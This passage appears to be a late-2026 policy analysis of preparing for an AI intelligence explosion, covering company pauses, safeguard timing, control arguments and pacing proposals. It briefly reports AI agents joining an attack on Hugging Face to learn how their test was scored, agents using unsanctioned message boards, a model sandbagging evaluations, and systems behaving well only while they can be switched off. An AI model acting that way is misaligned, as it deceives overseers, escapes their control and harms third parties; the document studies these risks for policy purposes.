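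Anthropic's shares rose about 10% that day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came as criticism was growing from AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies. Investors didn't panic, though one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before.

These pauses show that companies can slow down despite competition. They don't show that a company would stop during an intelligence explosion. The pauses were short, the companies chose when to end them, and none is known to have let a rival pull decisively ahead. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and Reuters interprets the choice of 14 days as a sign of the pressure on the company.

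The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety can keep up. That protects the public from misuse of those models, but an intelligence explosion would happen inside the laboratory. Withholding a model from customers could even speed up the loop by freeing chips for research. The delays to training and internal use and the 14-day wait are more relevant.

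### No earlier case to learn from

Engineers usually learn how to make machines safe by watching earlier ones fail. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and the first could leave no chance to try again. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes that self-improvement could also produce larger jumps between one model and the next. Society would then skip the moderately dangerous systems whose failures it might have learned from.

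A record without catastrophes would be weak evidence that later models are safe. If 100 models are released without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the risk per model is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 models without a catastrophe. Both figures are valid only if every model carries the same risk, but the worry is that later models will be more dangerous.

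One way to prepare is to learn from smaller failures. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, most often to learn how their test was scored. The incident shows that many agents can pursue an unauthorised goal together for days. It wasn't a small intelligence explosion, because the agents were trying to pass a test and weren't building better agents. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

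The investigators could establish all this because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They would learn less from an incident with models whose reasoning is less readable. The investigation also covered only one week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been communicating through unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so there had been earlier warnings.

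METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Aviation became safe largely by this method. But unlike a faulty aircraft valve, an AI system might behave well for as long as it can be switched off and badly afterwards. Studying small failures is therefore much better preparation for carelessness and rule-breaking than for a system that waits to misbehave.

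### Choosing a safeguard without a settled theory

Modellers disagree about what would limit a self-improving process, and the right safeguard depends on the answer.

Suppose experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a year. Halving its chips would leave enough for 50 and, if all experiments are equally useful, halve its progress. A 14-day wait before using a new model would barely slow progress, because the older model could keep running experiments in the meantime.

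Now suppose that software can keep improving on the chips already installed, and that the main limit is the generation time. Removing half the chips is then a weaker measure than it sounds. In Jones's equation with $\lambda = 1$, software would take twice as long to reach any given level, but $r$ would stay the same, so if progress had been accelerating it would go on doing so. A compulsory wait acts on the limit itself, because no round can be shorter than the wait. By Ord's theorem, that rules out a finite-time singularity. It doesn't rule out very fast growth, as one can see by assuming that each round makes the software 20% better:

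| Minimum wait | Most rounds in a year | Most growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 114-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 3-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 2-fold |

The 20% figure is invented, and longer rounds would probably bring larger gains, since people and older models keep working during the wait. Still, Anthropic's 14 days differ greatly from the wait Amodei recommended.

A fixed wait is useful because it slows fast processes the most. It lengthens a 90-day round by only 16%, but it turns a one-day round into one of 15 days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every five or six weeks, so its new rule might lengthen the current rounds by about a third. The rule depends on what counts as a new model, since a company that improved one model a little every day might never trigger the wait.

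The remaining possibility is that nobody knows what limits the process, which METR's tentative findings at Anthropic leave open. A safeguard would then have to act on the rise in capability itself, whether it came from chips, algorithms or data. Ord mentions speed limits on how much capability may rise in a month. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by about 15 points a year, so a limit of two points a month would permit progress at up to 1.6 times that rate.

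Such a limit depends on accurate measurement. Benchmark scores are noisy, and a model that can deliberately underperform without being detected, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, could appear to be under the limit when it isn't. Companies would also have to test models during development, because the jump might otherwise happen before anyone measured it.

People can act before they know which theory is right. A short wait does little harm if chips are the limit and helps a lot if generation time is, so adopting one now makes sense. Large cuts in computing power have serious downsides under either theory, and the case for them depends much more on evidence about whether experiments have to grow with training runs.

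### Whether control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, however much time and money they spend on it. In one of his arguments, someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" Whether or not the AI obeys, it has disobeyed. This shows that no system can follow every possible order. But people could still control a system that followed every order except the self-contradictory ones, just as a calculator is useful even though it can't divide by zero.

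He also appeals to limits on what computers can decide. Suppose a checker could examine any program and correctly determine whether it will ever do harm. For any program $Q$, we could write a new program that runs $Q$ in isolation and does something harmful if $Q$ ever finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when $Q$ finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

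The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every program. Engineers can choose which programs to run. They could use a checker that answers either "safe" or "don't know" and is always right when it answers "safe", and then run only the programs it calls safe. Programmers have proved important properties of some operating systems in this way. Nobody can yet do anything similar for a large neural network, partly because nobody can define "harm" precisely enough. Checking the systems companies are building now is therefore very hard, but it may still be possible for some systems they could build instead.

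Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. His strongest argument is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe forever, and any constant risk eventually leads to disaster. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, and over longer periods it falls towards zero. But the risk need not be constant. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. In general, if every year's risk is below 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

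Yampolskiy could answer that the risk is more likely to rise, as systems move further beyond the people overseeing them. He may be right, but that is a prediction about engineering that no theorem establishes. If the risk comes with each new model rather than each year, the yearly risk also depends on how many models a company builds. At 1% per model, a company that builds four a year runs a yearly risk of about 4%, and one that builds 26 runs a risk of 23%. Longer gaps between models would then reduce the yearly risk even if researchers learned nothing in the extra time, and anything useful they learned could lower the risk of the next model too.

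## Planning without a date or a destination

Some safeguards against a singularity that goes badly would take a few months to set up, and others would take ten years. To plan without a date, a planner only needs to know roughly how likely each safeguard is to be ready in time if work starts now, and how much that chance would fall if work started later.

### A worked example

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a government estimates a 20% chance of a singularity in 2028, a 40% chance of one in 2035, and a 40% chance that it comes after 2050 or never. These numbers are invented, but real forecasts disagree by about as much. The government is considering a safeguard that would take five years to set up, such as a system for checking that other countries are keeping to an AI agreement.

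If work starts now, the safeguard will be ready at the end of 2031. That is too late for 2028 but early enough otherwise, so the chance of being ready in time is 80%. If the government waits until the end of 2031 to start, the safeguard will be ready at the end of 2036. That is too late for 2035 as well, so the chance falls to 40%.

Slowing AI development might help too. Suppose the companies could postpone the 2028 arrival to the end of 2030. If the government started now, a safeguard that takes three years to prepare would be ready a year early, but one that takes five years would still be a year late.

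| Time the safeguard takes | Start now | Start at the end of 2031 | Start now and postpone the 2028 arrival to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 years | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 years | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 years | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In this example, the pause helps only the three-year safeguard, and only if somebody is building it. The ten-year safeguard will be ready at the end of 2036, so it would need a different pause. Postponing the 2035 arrival to 2037 would raise its chance of being ready in time from 40% to 80%.

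The example makes waiting look safer than it is. The government could put off the five-year safeguard until the end of 2029 without lowering its chance of having it ready in time, but only because the whole 40% falls in a single year. If that 40% were spread evenly over 2032 to 2039, every year of waiting, including the first, would lower that chance by five percentage points.

### Quantiles, hedges and false alarms

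An average date would be useless here because it depends on the year assigned to "after 2050 or never". If that answer counts as 2060, the average is 2044. If it counts as 2100, the average is 2060, and if there is any chance of "never", the average is infinite. A government that aimed to finish the five-year safeguard just before 2044 would have only a 40% chance of being in time. The median, 2035, is a better guide, but a government that planned only for 2035 would not have even one-year safeguards ready in 2028.

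Quantiles give a more useful rule. To have an 80% chance of being ready, the government must finish before the chance of arrival rises above 20%. In the example, that means finishing before 2035, so work on a five-year safeguard must start by the end of 2029. For a 95% chance, it would have to finish before 2028, so work should have started by the end of 2022. Because that date has passed, protection in 2028 requires a safeguard that takes less time to build, even if it is worse.

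The government has reason to hedge because only quick safeguards can help if a singularity comes early, while slow ones are worth starting now because they could be ready for a later one. If 2028 passes without a singularity, the chances of the two remaining cases rise to 50% each, and the government can stop spending on measures useful only as stopgaps.

Starting early will often turn out to have been unnecessary. If the five-year safeguard costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $B$, starting now makes a difference only if the singularity comes in 2035. It comes too soon in one of the other cases, and in the other the government could have waited. Even if the whole cost is wasted in both, starting now is worthwhile when

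$$0.4B > C$$

or when the loss averted is more than two and a half times the cost. So the government should go ahead with many safeguards even though it will probably regret the expense.

False alarms do more harm when the response is a pause. If a regulator tests every month for an intelligence explosion, and each test has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. An unnecessary audit office costs some salaries, but an unnecessary worldwide pause delays medicines and makes people less likely to believe the next alarm. It makes sense to act on weak evidence when a mistake would do little harm, and to require much stronger evidence for a long pause.

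### Four ways to choose under deep uncertainty

The calculations above need probabilities, and people may not agree on any. Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for problems such as water supply, is a way to find a plan that does tolerably well in every plausible case. One version measures a plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for the case that occurs.

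Suppose a quick safeguard takes one year and removes half of the harm, and a strong one takes five years and removes 90%. Waiting until the 2040s would allow a perfect safeguard. The table shows how much harm would remain out of 100:

| Plan | 2028 | 2035 | After 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguard only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong safeguard only | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
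| Quick safeguard, then the strong one | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the perfect safeguard | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Building both has by far the smallest regret, and people can see this without agreeing on how likely arrival in 2028 is. It also costs more, so the table supports it only if the extra money is small compared with the harm. The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide which cases are plausible enough to include. For example, if arrival in 2028 is impossible, including it would lead planners to waste money on the quick safeguard.

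Another approach is to make commitments that take effect when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers pause together if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one company's model. It notes that earlier calls for a moratorium weren't linked to such tests. People who disagree about dates can agree on a plan with a threshold, because those who expect slow progress expect the pause to come late or never.

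A capability threshold that triggers a response must be low enough to leave time for that response. If responding takes six months and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, the threshold must be at least 7.5 points below the dangerous level. At ten times that pace, the margin would have to be 75 points, or five years of progress at today's rate. A threshold set during steady growth could therefore be far too high once an intelligence explosion begins. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the limits of measurement matter for both companies' internal evaluations and regulation.

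Planners can also keep options open. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular kinds of automated AI research. If nobody ever uses this ability, little is lost. But a government can abuse the power to pause research, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. An option can also expire, because a country six months ahead of its rivals can't pause alone for a year and still be ahead.

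The last approach is to concentrate on early dates, because only people working now can help if a singularity comes early. If it comes late, other people will have decades to prepare and will know more. This reasoning is sound, provided that "early" means the earliest date by which the work could be finished. That date is 2028 for a safeguard that takes one year and 2035 for one that takes five, so worrying about 2028 is pointless for the longer project. If everybody worked only on the nearest date, nobody would start the projects that take ten years.

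Work on safeguards that take a long time to put in place should start now, without waiting for a signal. Thresholds are better for disruptive measures, such as a pause in AI development, that people can adopt quickly if they have prepared them.

### Reporting and auditing

Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI or Anthropic, propose three priorities for policymakers: tracking how far companies have automated their AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society for its effects. They argue that many preparations must begin before the capabilities arrive, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to put in place.

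Their first and most developed priority is for companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate $r$. Companies would also report what share of research contributions comes from AI, who decides to give an internal system more responsibility, and what has gone wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't cover internal research adequately or don't specify what to measure. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear plants.

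Proposals for steering AI development include limits on how fast AI capabilities advance and isolated networks for risky tests. Governments could also support safety research with prizes or computing power. Preparing society includes making emergency plans, developing medical defences against AI-designed pathogens, and giving citizens access to AI that can help them challenge unlawful government conduct.

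The main weakness of the list is that it presents almost everything as something policymakers "should consider", without giving costs or an order. The worked example suggests starting with reporting, which takes little time to set up and would improve every later decision, and with the slowest projects, such as developing ways to verify an international agreement.

Ord also thinks it may be good policy to require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement training on problems with checkable answers. A steady fall in these times would be a warning sign that might not show up in benchmark scores. But the requirement would have to specify which loop counts, since some take seconds and others months. As of December 2026, the published milestones of the White House's agreement with AI companies included nothing of this kind.

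### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He acknowledges that delay does harm, and writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. But he has become convinced that investing in safety is not enough by itself.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes three steps that Amodei proposed. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would then extend the coordination to authoritarian states. He wasn't proposing a moratorium. He also asked for antitrust waivers, because coordination between competitors might otherwise be illegal. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development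 slow down?* reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and said companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law. Musk made no commitment, writing only that "Dario is right".

Some critics objected to who was making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason for a government rather than Anthropic to set the pace of development, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe. Nadella of Microsoft supported outside auditors but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control AI.

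Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. Amodei's plan is open to this complaint because democratic countries would agree on the limits before China joined.

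The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for international action from the start, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that pacing can also apply within a single country. The group's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks that starting at home may be better. It argues that slower American progress would slow China too, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

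Amodei published a second part on 30 November, when Anthropic announced its latest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it a step in the right direction. But he reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, and Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He also disagrees with Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China refused a deal, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

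Much of this disagreement is about how much more time researchers need to make superintelligence safe. A domestic slowdown might provide one year, but only an international agreement can provide ten. Nobody knows which they need, which is a reason to start work on verification now, since an agreement would require it and little would be lost if one year proved enough. An immediate unilateral pause is harder to justify, because it uses up part of America's lead before anyone knows whether China will negotiate. The blogger Zvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people who disagree about pacing mostly disagree about how fast AI would advance without it. That doesn't explain the whole dispute here, since Amodei and Lifland both expect fast progress.

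### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

The American government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

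The accord has had deadlines since 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and publish a timetable for controls on cyber and biological risks.

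These safeguards could be in place well before 2028. But the companies choose their own auditors and must hire them a month before the standards are due, so at first it may be unclear what the auditors are checking. The published milestones don't limit how fast capability may rise, and a company that misses a deadline has broken no law. Karpf's question about self-regulation applies here too. The accord would be more useful if the auditors published their findings and the government could act on them.

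The United States and China have also started talking. After a summit in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to reduce the risk of conflict, so the channel is a sensible start. But the talks don't commit either side to slowing down, and on 1 December Lifland was still arguing for a deal that would.

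### Thorstad's case for looking elsewhere

Thorstad thinks doubts about the singularity should change what people do. One of his examples involves a few companies that offer to freeze people or scan their brains in the hope that a later civilisation will revive them. Both procedures kill anyone who is still alive. The further away a singularity is, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company to close first, so accepting the offer becomes a worse gamble.

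Another example is the windfall clause, which would require an AI company to share profits above a very high level. If a singularity is coming, such clauses are among the most important policies in the world, because a few companies could soon control most of the economy. Thorstad says they would still be important without a singularity, but less urgent.

He also argues that anyone who warns of catastrophe without a singularity has more to prove. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete, so it is harder to see how one AI system could take over. Less powerful systems might cause financial disasters or misfire weapons without being able to destroy humanity. Even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do that. And if the danger is distant, safety research on today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for older rule-based programs may not help with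 neural networks. Future generations will be richer and better informed, so it may be best to leave the work to them. Meanwhile, people could work on problems for which there is better evidence, such as bias, opaque decisions and job disruption.

The argument for leaving work to later generations is strong if a singularity comes after 2050, but it doesn't apply to a safeguard that takes five years to build and may be needed in 2035. Research on particular systems may well become obsolete, but experienced auditors and a working system for reporting incidents would be useful with many kinds of AI. The two agendas also overlap, since Chan and colleagues want more transparency and plans for job losses too. Thorstad's doubts are a good reason to prefer safeguards that would be worth having even without a singularity.

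### Small probabilities of vast stakes

If Thorstad is right and the chances in the worked example should be a twentieth as large (1% for 2028 and 2% for 2035), starting the five-year safeguard now is worthwhile only if it would avert a loss more than 50 times its cost. Few public projects would pass that test, but one that might prevent human extinction could pass easily.

Bostrom once calculated that if the Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. Many people are suspicious of this arithmetic because it can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, where a large enough imaginary future justifies almost any expense, however unlikely it is to help.

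The obvious solution, ignoring very small probabilities, can be evaded by dividing a risk into smaller ones. If a government ignores every risk below one in a million, a company could divide a project with a risk of one in 100,000 into 20 parts, each with a risk of one in two million, and the government would ignore them all. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory must sometimes recommend giving up a sure benefit for a minuscule chance of something enormous, or sometimes recommend passing up enormous gains to avoid tiny risks, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

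Thorstad raises a different objection, about the size of the stakes. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last only about another century even if it gets past AI safely. The vast future in Bostrom's calculation exists only if the other risks also become very small.

Planners can often avoid the dispute over future generations by counting only people who are alive now. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in 500, the expected loss is 16 million of the eight billion people alive, which is enough to justify a great deal of spending. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and a large programme can be justified only by counting people in the distant future. Most forecasts and risk estimates of 2026 are far above one in 500, though they are guesses. Any particular safeguard may fail to prevent the disaster, so planners should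 multiply the expected loss by the safeguard's chance of success before they compare costs. If that chance is 1%, the safeguard would save an expected 160,000 lives in the first case, which is still comparable to the toll of a major war.

### Goals for the transition

A plan for a singularity has to set goals for the transition, as MacAskill's proposal for a viatopia does, because nobody can describe a good end state in enough detail to plan from it. For example, people should be able to stop a dangerous system, no company or ruler should escape all checks, and outsiders should be able to learn what the most advanced systems can do. Anyone can tell whether these conditions hold in a given year, but not whether the world is on course for an undefined utopia.

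Not knowing the destination is also a reason to prefer steps that people can reverse. A rule that expires after two years is easy to correct, but it would be hard to take power back from AI systems that already run the courts or the army. Chan and colleagues propose requiring AI systems in government to follow the law and letting the public see the specifications for how they behave. Both measures would help people notice a mistake while they can still undo it.

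The easier a promise is to reverse, the less credible it is. China has little reason to slow down if the United States can leave an agreement at a month's notice, and Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause. One solution is to make safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen. A company could adopt a stricter rule immediately, but would have to publish its reasons and wait six months before relaxing one.

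The timing of reviews should depend on AI progress as well as the calendar. If the parties reviewed an agreement after every five-point rise in the Epoch index, they would meet about every four months at today's pace. At ten times that pace, they would have to meet every 12 days, which no treaty organisation could manage. The parties should therefore decide in advance what happens if a review is late, and the safest default is for the companies to wait until it is finished.
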